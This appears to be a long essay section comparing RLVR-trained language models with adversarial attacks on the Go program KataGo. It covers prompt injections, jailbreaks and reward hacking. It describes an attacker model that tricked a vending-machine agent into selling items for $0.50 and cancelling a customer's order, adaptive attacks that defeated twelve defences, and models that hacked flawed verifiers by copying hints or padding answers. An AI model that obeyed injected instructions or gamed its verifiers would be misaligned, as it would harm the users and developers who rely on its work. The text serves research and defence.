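The dependence is easiest to see in subjects that pretraining barely covers. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to program in Q, a terse, right-to-left language for financial databases. The model had seen some Q in pretraining, but before reinforcement learning it solved none of the test problems, and only 3.1% of its programs were valid Q. GRPO raised the share of valid programs to 89.1%, but the model still solved only 5.0% of the problems.

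The researchers then repeated the training with worked examples placed before some of the problems. The share of problems with examples fell from half at the start of training to none by the end. Without examples in its prompts, this model solved 26.3% of the test problems. Both runs used the same verifier and starting model, so the first model had been held back mainly by its failure to find good programs during training.

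A low starting success rate doesn't always prevent learning, however. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began with 1.3% accuracy both at sorting words alphabetically and at carrying out a series of operations on a grid of numbers. GRPO raised its accuracy to 53% on sorting but only 6% on the grid task. Pretraining had presumably left the model much closer to a working method for sorting than its initial score suggested. This makes it hard to predict from a model's first attempts which tasks it will learn through RLVR.

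### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

If RLVR leaves gaps, a model might fail some questions that look far easier than those it usually answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

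The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They also gave at least one correct answer for every family within four tries. But their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

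Much of that fall is what we would expect when a small error rate compounds. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower score matters to someone who needs every answer to be right, but it doesn't show that the variants exposed some special fragility.

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four tries. This selection is a mild version of an adversary's search, and it makes the scores lower than they would be on easy questions in general. But newer models faced questions that older ones had gotten wrong, much as later KataGo networks faced the original cyclic adversary. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably score lower on questions found by a new search for its own mistakes.

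RLVR probably did not cause most of these errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. If a model misreads the picture, better reasoning will still start from the wrong facts. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, but notes that these failures do not establish their causes. To attribute the errors to RLVR, researchers would need to test the same model before and after that training and find that it had increased the errors or failed to reduce them.

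RLVR could plausibly leave a small error rate on text questions. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight answers if all are correct, just as it gets none if all are wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in about 92% of groups, and those groups have no effect on training. When an error appears, it receives a large negative advantage, so training can still reduce the error rate, but it has few chances to do so.

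Adding irrelevant text is a more direct test because it leaves the underlying problem unchanged. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that make models fail at mathematics when added to a problem. The chance of a wrong answer more than doubled when they added a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. They found such sentences by attacking DeepSeek-V3 and then used them successfully on DeepSeek-R1, which has the same pretraining but far more training on verifiable rewards.

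This is closer to the attack on KataGo, since an optimizer found the inputs and an exact verifier could score the task. But it is less severe, because doubling a low error rate still leaves most answers correct, while KataGo lost nearly every game. The transfer from V3 to R1 also suggests that the weakness existed before most of R1's reinforcement learning. If so, RLVR failed to remove the weakness, which is a less serious criticism than saying RLVR created it.

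### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, models solved many mathematical problems that no one had known how to solve. They should have failed at these if RLVR produced competence only on the problems and methods that training contained. In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the few months before djbinder wrote, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems.

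A release by OpenAI in October better indicates how broad the ability is. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for a single object that breaks a conjecture. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

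Some of the proofs also used approaches that specialists had not. One concerns whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but the model's proof does not use such a definition. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these papers could do many new things with them.

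No training set contained the solutions to these problems, so it would be wrong to conclude from the Go results that models are competent only within their training distribution. We can't tell from the results how much of the ability came from RLVR. Pretraining supplied background knowledge, and the models also explored at length while working on each problem, as KataGo does when it searches before a move.

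We also can't learn much from them about adversarial robustness. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems and fully solved about 234 of them, or 6%. In research this is a triumph, because one good attempt at a problem is enough, a failed attempt does little harm, and a proof checker or a mathematician can pick out the successes. A robust model has to succeed consistently, since an attacker needs only one input on which it fails. KataGo also played superbly in countless positions it had never seen, but its play there gave no sign of its weakness with loops.

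### Where the comparison with Go is weakest

Pretraining is the largest difference between KataGo and a language model. KataGo learned about loops mainly from wins and losses, while a language model has read explanations, proofs and corrections of common mistakes, and may be able to use an explanation much as people do. But pretraining also has gaps, as the experiments with Q show, and a weakness from pretraining can persist through all later training.

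RLVR also covers many kinds of task. KataGo only played Go, and its flawed way of judging loops rarely made it lose. A language model that relies on a bad shortcut in mathematics may lose reward for it in programming or science. But training on many subjects doesn't guarantee varied problems within each one. KataGo's training had included both the superko rule and the shapes used in the gift attack, and it still failed when the two interacted.

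Training against an answer key also differs from self-play, where KataGo's opponent had the same blind spot as KataGo, because the key doesn't share the language model's blind spots. If the model confidently makes a mistake on a training problem, the verifier marks the answer wrong every time, so a long-standing error is less likely to survive on problems like those in the training set.

When a Go program improves, its opponent automatically improves too. A language model has no such opponent, and a fixed list of problems becomes less useful as the model learns to solve them. Developers can add harder problems, but someone has to find them first. These can include problems that people have found models getting wrong, just as KataGo's developers added cyclic positions.

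## Are jailbreaks and prompt injections the same kind of failure?

A language model has no opponent during RLVR, but it may well face one in use. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone gives the model instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if it is in an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task.

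Jailbreaks and prompt injections resemble the attack on KataGo in how attackers find them and in how often they get past defences. But much of the training they defeat relied on judges or preferences instead of exact rewards, so they are weaker evidence about training on verifiable rewards than the resemblance suggests.

### How close is the resemblance to Go?

Like the KataGo network under attack, a deployed language model doesn't learn from successful attacks, so anyone can reuse them until the developer retrains the model or adds a filter. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so an attack that fails the first time may succeed on the fifth.

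Attacking a language model agent can take far less access and effort than attacking a Go program. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who could see only whether an attack had worked. Over six rounds, a second language model used the results so far to write new attacks. The resulting attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an undefended agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million games because it started from random parameters, whereas a language model that writes attacks has already learned a great deal about how people phrase requests and lay out documents.

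Attacks on language models carry over from one system to another, but unevenly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. The researchers ran an early version against nine frozen models, then tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model also worked on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests the attacker had learned weaknesses specific to each model. The cyclic adversary also transferred poorly, winning only a few per cent of its games against other Go programs.

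The weakest part of the comparison is the claim that a person would have avoided the mistake. In one test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Most shopkeepers would have noticed something was wrong. But people also fall for forged messages, and although amateurs have beaten the Go adversary, none has shown that they would resist these attacks. A fair test would give people the same emails, pages and instructions and measure how often they were fooled.

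The attackers also differed in strength. The Go adversary was a terrible player, so its wins could not have come from being better at Go. GPT-Red is a strong model that started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its success is therefore less surprising than KataGo's defeat, although a much weaker attacker could copy an attack once GPT-Red had found it.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

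The closest parallel with Go is that defences that stop known attacks can fail against new ones. KataGo's developers trained it to withstand the original adversary, and new adversaries then beat it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software not adapted to the defence.

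Nasr and colleagues used four sources of attacks: a method that follows the model's gradients, a search in which a language model revises earlier attacks, reinforcement learning, and people. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work. For the reinforcement learning attack, they trained a language model with GRPO, an algorithm often used in RLVR.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
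|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Tests that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
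| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign shows how misleading a fixed test can be. It let through 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark but 96% of adaptive attacks. Its developers had trained it on attacks prepared in advance, and its robustness did not generalise to new ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers had the same problem, and that only training that keeps searching for new attacks has given them meaningful robustness.

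More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the humans, because only one of them had to succeed in each scenario. Even so, the automated search alone would have missed many weaknesses.

The percentages don't measure how hard the defences were to break. The researchers used a lot of computing power because they only wanted to know whether a determined attacker could succeed. With fewer resources and less information, Ma and colleagues got past PIGuard in 28.0% of cases when it protected GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% when it protected Gemini-2.5-Flash. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a defence that stops most attackers with few resources may be worth having even if one with more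 resources can defeat it. The fixed benchmark was still misleading, because PIGuard had stopped every attack in it.

### GPT-Red: self-play with a dedicated attacker

Self-play never rewarded KataGo's opponent for finding positions that KataGo misjudged. OpenAI's training of GPT-Red added an opponent with that job. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The training software picks a defender model and a task, such as answering a question from search results.
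2. It chooses one place where the attacker may insert text, usually the output of a single tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender delete a directory.
3. The attacker drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It can see how the defender responded and sometimes how probable each word of the response was. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack.
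4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place.
6. The software scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards differ by type of attack:

| Attack | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward | How the software scores it |
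|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Making the defender break an instruction from the developer | Keeping to the instruction | Programs check the output, for instance for a secret number |
| Indirect injection | Achieving the malicious goal within the rules | Resisting the attack and finishing the user's task | Checks specific to each task |
| Jailbreak | Getting an answer close to the most harmful one possible | Refusing, or giving a safe answer | A rubric |

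The defender needs a reward for finishing its task, because otherwise it could resist every injection by doing nothing. The attacker's and defender's rewards are often not exact opposites, so unlike in Go, one side's gain is not always the other's loss.

When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. David Wu had blamed a similar problem for the slow progress of repeated attack and defence in Go. To address this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to probe each one for its particular weakness. In smaller experiments, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the training doesn't seem to have cycled between strategies as play in rock-paper-scissors can.

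OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. The attacks on KataGo used only a fraction of the computing power needed to train KataGo itself, so GPT-Red was a serious attempt to make the attacker keep up with the model it attacks.

OpenAI's announcement post *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the system with people on scenarios from an earlier competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors. Part of this advantage came from testing attacks on the defender before submitting one. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace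 and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

### How robust did the defenders become?

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. To test whether the resistance generalised, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also set aside for testing one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every attack that people had written for the earlier competition, as the one apparent failure turned out to be a grading mistake.

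When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. In its post, OpenAI reports that the version called GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections. The company also found no loss of ordinary ability. In Go, by contrast, the nine rounds of attack and defence left the victim weaker at ordinary play.

These results are impressive, but GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so it had not trained against GPT-5.6. It could still adapt by trying an attack, reading the reply and trying again, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. In Go, though, training attackers against the defended programs repeatedly uncovered new weaknesses.

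Results on an outside benchmark were less favorable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 1,810 selected indirect injections by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates how well AI systems withstand attacks. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol an estimated 27.0% of the time. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after more training of the same kind, was 8.5%. On OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

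Much of the gap between 99.79% and the Gray Swan result could come from the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 3% in 15 attempts and 88% in 1,000. Attacks are not independent in practice, and the two tests used different scenarios. But the calculation shows why a model that blocks nearly every attack can still be a poor safeguard against an attacker who can try a thousand times.

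Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved" and note that GPT-Red had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks than with other attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the versions released that August resisted jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. So robustness improved much more against the attacks GPT-Red had practised most than against jailbreaks. This is only suggestive, because the August versions ran at their lowest reasoning setting and OpenAI regarded the jailbreak results as provisional.

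OpenAI put more effort into preventing jailbreaks for Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful hacking help in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did better against attackers that could adapt over several turns. Those attackers differed considerably from the ones in its training, so the improvement is better evidence of generalisation.

### Smaller experiments with attackers and defenders

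Academic experiments are far smaller, but they vary one part of the training at a time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a separate defender together. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its basic meaning, and the defender has to answer harmless requests and avoid giving harmful help.

Paulus and colleagues rewarded the attacker when the defender helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. If the attacker's reward had instead been the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could have won by making the defender produce gibberish. A judge model compares two responses and picks the better one, instead of giving each a score.

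The table compares this method, AdvGame, with an earlier one called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. It gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless requests that each model still answered. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise the attack after each attempt. GCG uses the defender's gradients and tends to produce unreadable text.

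| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | PAIR | TAP | GCG | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| | AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 25.0 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| | AdvGame | 7.4 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

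AdvGame made both models much harder to jailbreak with readable text, but GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The attacks also ran with their default settings, whereas Nasr and colleagues recommend attacks designed around the defence. The improvement for Llama had a serious drawback, since the model refused almost a third of these harmless requests. It became slightly more willing to answer a second set of harmless requests, so the drawback depends on which requests one tests.

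According to the paper's theoretical analysis, if the defender could choose its response to every possible prompt separately, its best response to each one would not depend on the attacker. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and learns only from the prompts that appear in training, so the attacker matters mainly because it determines which difficult prompts the defender trains on.

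In experiments by Paulus and colleagues, however, a less reliable judge did more damage than a weaker attacker, so better coverage was not the most important factor on every test. When they stopped training Qwen's attacker to improve its jailbreaks, the success rate of the fixed attacks rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on one set and from 8.5% to 16.6% on another. When they instead had the judge score responses one at a time, the two rates rose to 14.1% and 30.8%.

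### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Newer models are generally more robust than older ones, but they have also had more training against attacks, so the trend doesn't show that size or general ability is responsible. Comparisons within one generation provide little evidence that size helps. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna did slightly better than Sol despite being smaller.

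Anthropic's results for its more capable models are also mixed. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks, according to Anthropic, but its scores on safety tests for coding and computer use were between those of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. These results show no sign of the trend that Tseng and colleagues found in Go, where networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger.

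The effect of longer reasoning is harder to isolate. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Extended thinking didn't prevent these failures, but it may not have caused them either, because the environment also changed.

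The rise from 17.8% to 78.6% is slower than it looks, because if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time. Probably, nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others an early attempt succeeded. As with KataGo, a single average would hide this difference.

More computation helps attackers. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that could revise its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of separate attempts, and its lead tended to grow with the number of attempts. GPT-Red also kept improving when given more time. Attackers can reason for longer when defenders do, so a test that gives extra reasoning only to the defender may exaggerate the benefit.

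### Why a jailbreak says little about exact rewards

KataGo was trained only to win, and it lost because it misjudged the position. A jailbroken model usually hasn't misjudged the task it is doing. If it writes working instructions for a dangerous procedure, it has shown skill that its developer wanted it to withhold. Developers train models both to help users and to refuse some requests, and a successful jailbreak makes the training to help prevail over the training to refuse.

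These aims compete in the results for Llama, where training that made the model better at refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones. No change to a Go program's training involves this particular trade-off, because miscounting the liberties of a loop has no benefit that the program would lose by learning to count them correctly.

The reward also comes from a different source. Whether a response gives too much help to a criminal can't be checked against an answer key. Paulus and colleagues used a judge's preferences, and OpenAI scored jailbreaks with a rubric. When a model fails in an area this training was meant to cover, the judgments may have been wrong, the training may not have included similar requests, or both. Only missing requests would resemble KataGo's failure, and we can't tell from a successful jailbreak which was responsible.

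Some jailbreaks probably come from gaps in the training examples. A model that refuses a plain request but grants it after an attacker rewords it has learned too narrow a version of the rule, much as KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that failed on loops. This supports the general claim that behaviour may not extend beyond the training examples, but not the narrower claim that models trained on exact rewards are especially prone to this, because here a judge supplied the reward.

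Direct prompt injections are a better match because a program can often check whether a model obeyed its developer's instruction, so the defender's reward can be close to exact. In a controlled experiment on such tasks, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same kind of model with the ability to test its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. Defenders facing the attacker that kept learning improved fastest and ended up most robust to attacks they had not trained on. The reward was still imperfect, because attackers often found ambiguous requests where the program recorded a violation even though the defender's reply was reasonable.

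All three defenders had the same kind of reward, so the difference in their robustness came from the attacks they practised on. This is the strongest language-model evidence for the argument from Go, because an exact reward alone did not make the defenders equally robust, while a better search for failures improved them. It also weakens any pessimistic reading of the Go result, because the defenders improved when the opponent changed and the reward stayed the same.

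Ordinary RLVR could plausibly leave a model open to indirect injections for the same reason. If every search result and file in training is trustworthy, a model that treats whatever it reads as true and acts on it will seldom lose reward for doing so. That would be a clear case of poor coverage. To establish this, researchers would need to attack the same model before and after training on tasks with only trustworthy text, then repeat the training with hostile text mixed in. Comparing OpenAI's production models doesn't settle the question, because they changed in many ways between versions.

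### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can also assume that some injections will fool the model and prevent those injections from causing serious harm. Similarly, KataGo's patch blocked the passing trick without teaching the network anything about the scoring rule, though it caused new mistakes in seki.

Ma and colleagues tested four designs that restrict an agent in a similar way. Two of them, Progent and DRIFT, infer the tools the agent should need from the user's request and block calls that don't fit. The other two, CaMeL and ROPE, track where each piece of information came from, so that text from an untrusted web page can't determine, for example, who receives a payment. None of these designs has to detect an attack from its wording.

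On GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, compared with 15.4% to 33.4% against three filters that had done well on fixed attacks. Adaptive attacks still succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as fixed ones, perhaps because it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. As long as their rules are correct, CaMeL and ROPE should be immune to attacks that only change the wording.

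Restricted agents also complete fewer of their ordinary tasks. DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed when it was not under attack from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL caused the largest drop of all ten defences on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered completion by at most 7 percentage points, which makes them look like a good compromise, although some of the same researchers designed ROPE.

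These designs work best when the user says exactly what to do. A request to change an address to a specific new one gives the software clear limits, while a request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever wrote the list choose the actions. With no defence, even the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when requests were open-ended like this, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, often by allowing the agent only to read information when the request was open-ended. That restriction is safe, but it prevents the agent from completing most to-do lists.

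Restricting tools does little against jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and the answer itself may be the harm. OpenAI combines the model's refusals with classifiers for dangerous content and monitoring for abuse. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it retests the model as people report new ones. The search ran on faster hardware than the training of the cyclic Go adversary and took at least 13 times as many GPU hours, but it covers only the kinds of attack it can find.

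## Is reward hacking the same kind of failure?

KataGo was trained on an exact reward, and an outside adversary exploited mistakes in KataGo's play. In reward hacking, the model being trained exploits mistakes in the verifier.

In both reward hacking and attacks on Go programs, an optimizer exploits a fixed system that does well on ordinary inputs. But a hack that succeeds because the verifier was wrong is not evidence about what models fail to learn from exact reward signals.

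### True reward and verifier reward

An answer's true reward is 1 if it does what the task's author wanted and 0 otherwise. Its verifier reward is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use "hack" to mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, whether or not the model has any notion of cheating.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the absolute value of a number, so that 4 and −4 both give 4. The test suite tries 0, 3 and 7. A program that simply returns its input passes all three tests but fails on every negative number. If two of eight attempts are correct, two return the input unchanged and four crash, GRPO computes these advantages:

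| Program | Attempts | Advantage under the true reward | Advantage under the verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Returns its input unchanged | 2 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Crashes | 4 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Training on the true reward would make the wrong program less likely, but these tests reinforce it exactly as much as the correct one. More training on the same tests can't distinguish the two programs, but adding a test on −4 would.

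A flawed verifier is most dangerous on problems the model can't yet solve. If seven attempts fail and the eighth passes the tests with a hack, the hack gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. With an exact verifier, all eight attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing from the group. A gap in exploration can therefore teach the model a hack when the verifier is flawed, instead of just leaving it without a skill.

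Real test suites often have such holes. An audit by Shreshth Rajan found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, accept an incorrect fix (cited in Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*).

### A borderline case in Go

KataGo's losses by early passing fall between the two kinds of failure, because the adversary won under the scoring rule in games that a human player would have judged as wins for KataGo.

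If the true reward is winning under the rules KataGo trained with, the verifier was right and KataGo blundered. But Go players who dismissed the exploit were in effect judging the game as people ordinarily do, and by that standard the verifier was wrong and the adversary hacked it. The cyclic attack is not ambiguous in this way, because KataGo lost its stones and lost the game by either standard.

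### Can a model manipulate a fixed verifier?

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers, such as unit tests, as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", meaning the model in training. The word "directly" is important because a model can still raise its reward when the verifier is a separate program it can't change, but only by writing answers that the program already accepts.

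A fixed verifier can't become more lenient, which rules out one way of cheating. When Dash and colleagues let a model grade its own answers during training, it could also earn more reward by grading more leniently. By step 400, its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, a decline they attribute to the grader approving almost everything. With a fixed verifier, a model can still find the mistakes the verifier has always made.

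Moya and colleagues work out when this makes a model worse. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). In the absolute-value example *p* and *q* are both 0.5, so 25% of answers are correct. If training raised *p* to 0.9 and *q* to 0.8, the average reward would nearly double while the share of correct answers fell to 18%. In general, correctness falls when

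*p* · d*q*/d*t* > (1 − *q*) · d*p*/d*t*

where *t* is training time. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall.

Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, so it isn't obvious why hacks should ever gain on them. The simplest case has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, with a separate adjustable score for each. The paper's equation for the balance between hacks and correct answers then reduces to

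d/d*t* log(probability of the hack / probability of the correct answer) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

When a verifier accepts both correct solutions and hacks, the more common of the two grows faster because training samples it more often. In this case, a hack's share of the accepted answers increases only if it is already more than half.

But a language model doesn't have a separate score for each answer. One habit, such as copying a hint, may work on thousands of problems that each need a different correct solution, so hacks can spread from a smaller share of accepted answers. In a simulated problem, correctness fell throughout training when hacks started as half of the accepted answers. When they started at 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 10%, it kept rising.

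The researchers then tried Qwen2-0.5B, a real but very small language model with about half a billion parameters. It had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors before them, so copying the hint was always a hack. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

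This shows how strongly training can amplify a hack, but not that the model would have found it by itself. The researchers put the hint in every prompt and first fine-tuned the model on a mixture containing 30% hacks. Other work suggests that models don't always need such help. Moya and colleagues cite experiments by Lukas Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. After RLVR, the models often listed each example's label instead, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only those examples.

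### Why the training log can't reveal a hack

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably catch hacks by watching training, however closely, without some other source of information about correctness. Suppose the person who set the absolute-value task cared only about numbers from zero upwards. Returning the input unchanged would then be correct, but the log would contain the same prompts, answers, rewards and updates as when it is a hack. A monitor therefore can't tell a good solution from a hack using the log alone.

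Someone who reads the program and knows what its author wanted can tell the difference, but the proof excludes this extra information. The researchers tested a version of training that audits some accepted answers for true correctness and pushes the model away from the hacks it finds. The digit model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. Partial auditing probably worked so well because all the hacks were of one kind. Training would not directly push the model away from a particular hack if no audit had found it.

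### Which verifier errors do the most damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which they could compute the true reward exactly and then introduce one error at a time. Rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can find every smallest set of features that determines the decision.

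The true score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that are necessary) and recall (the share of necessary features that the model cites). If three features are necessary and the model cites those three and five others, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and its F1 is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision would give the same explanation a perfect score.

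The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with each verifier and tested it on rules it had not seen. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used in training | What was wrong with it | True score (0.731 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignored unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignored unnecessary features | 0.692 |
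| Decision only | Ignored all the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | Misread some citations | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | Misread more citations | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated rules | Lacked one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | Imperfect reading of the explanation | 0.865 |

When trained with the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. In one run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Training the same starting model with the exact verifier improved it, so the error in the reward caused the decline.

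The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single run, although the sufficiency verifier was an ordinary deterministic program. This makes sense because training compares attempts with one another, so a verifier can score every attempt too low without affecting the update, as long as it ranks them correctly. In pairs of explanations with different true scores, the sufficiency verifier scored the worse one higher 21% of the time, compared with 9% for the judge. Whether a program or a model gives the reward matters less here than whether the scoring mistakes reward something the model in training can easily do.

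The decision-only verifier caused a different problem. The model nearly always chose the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all its attempts earned full marks and it learned nothing. The verifier scored decisions exactly, but it did not reward better explanations.

How much damage padding does is uncertain. Training with the sufficiency verifier originally lowered the model's score by 0.218 points compared with exact training. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 points and was clearly distinguishable from zero in only seven.

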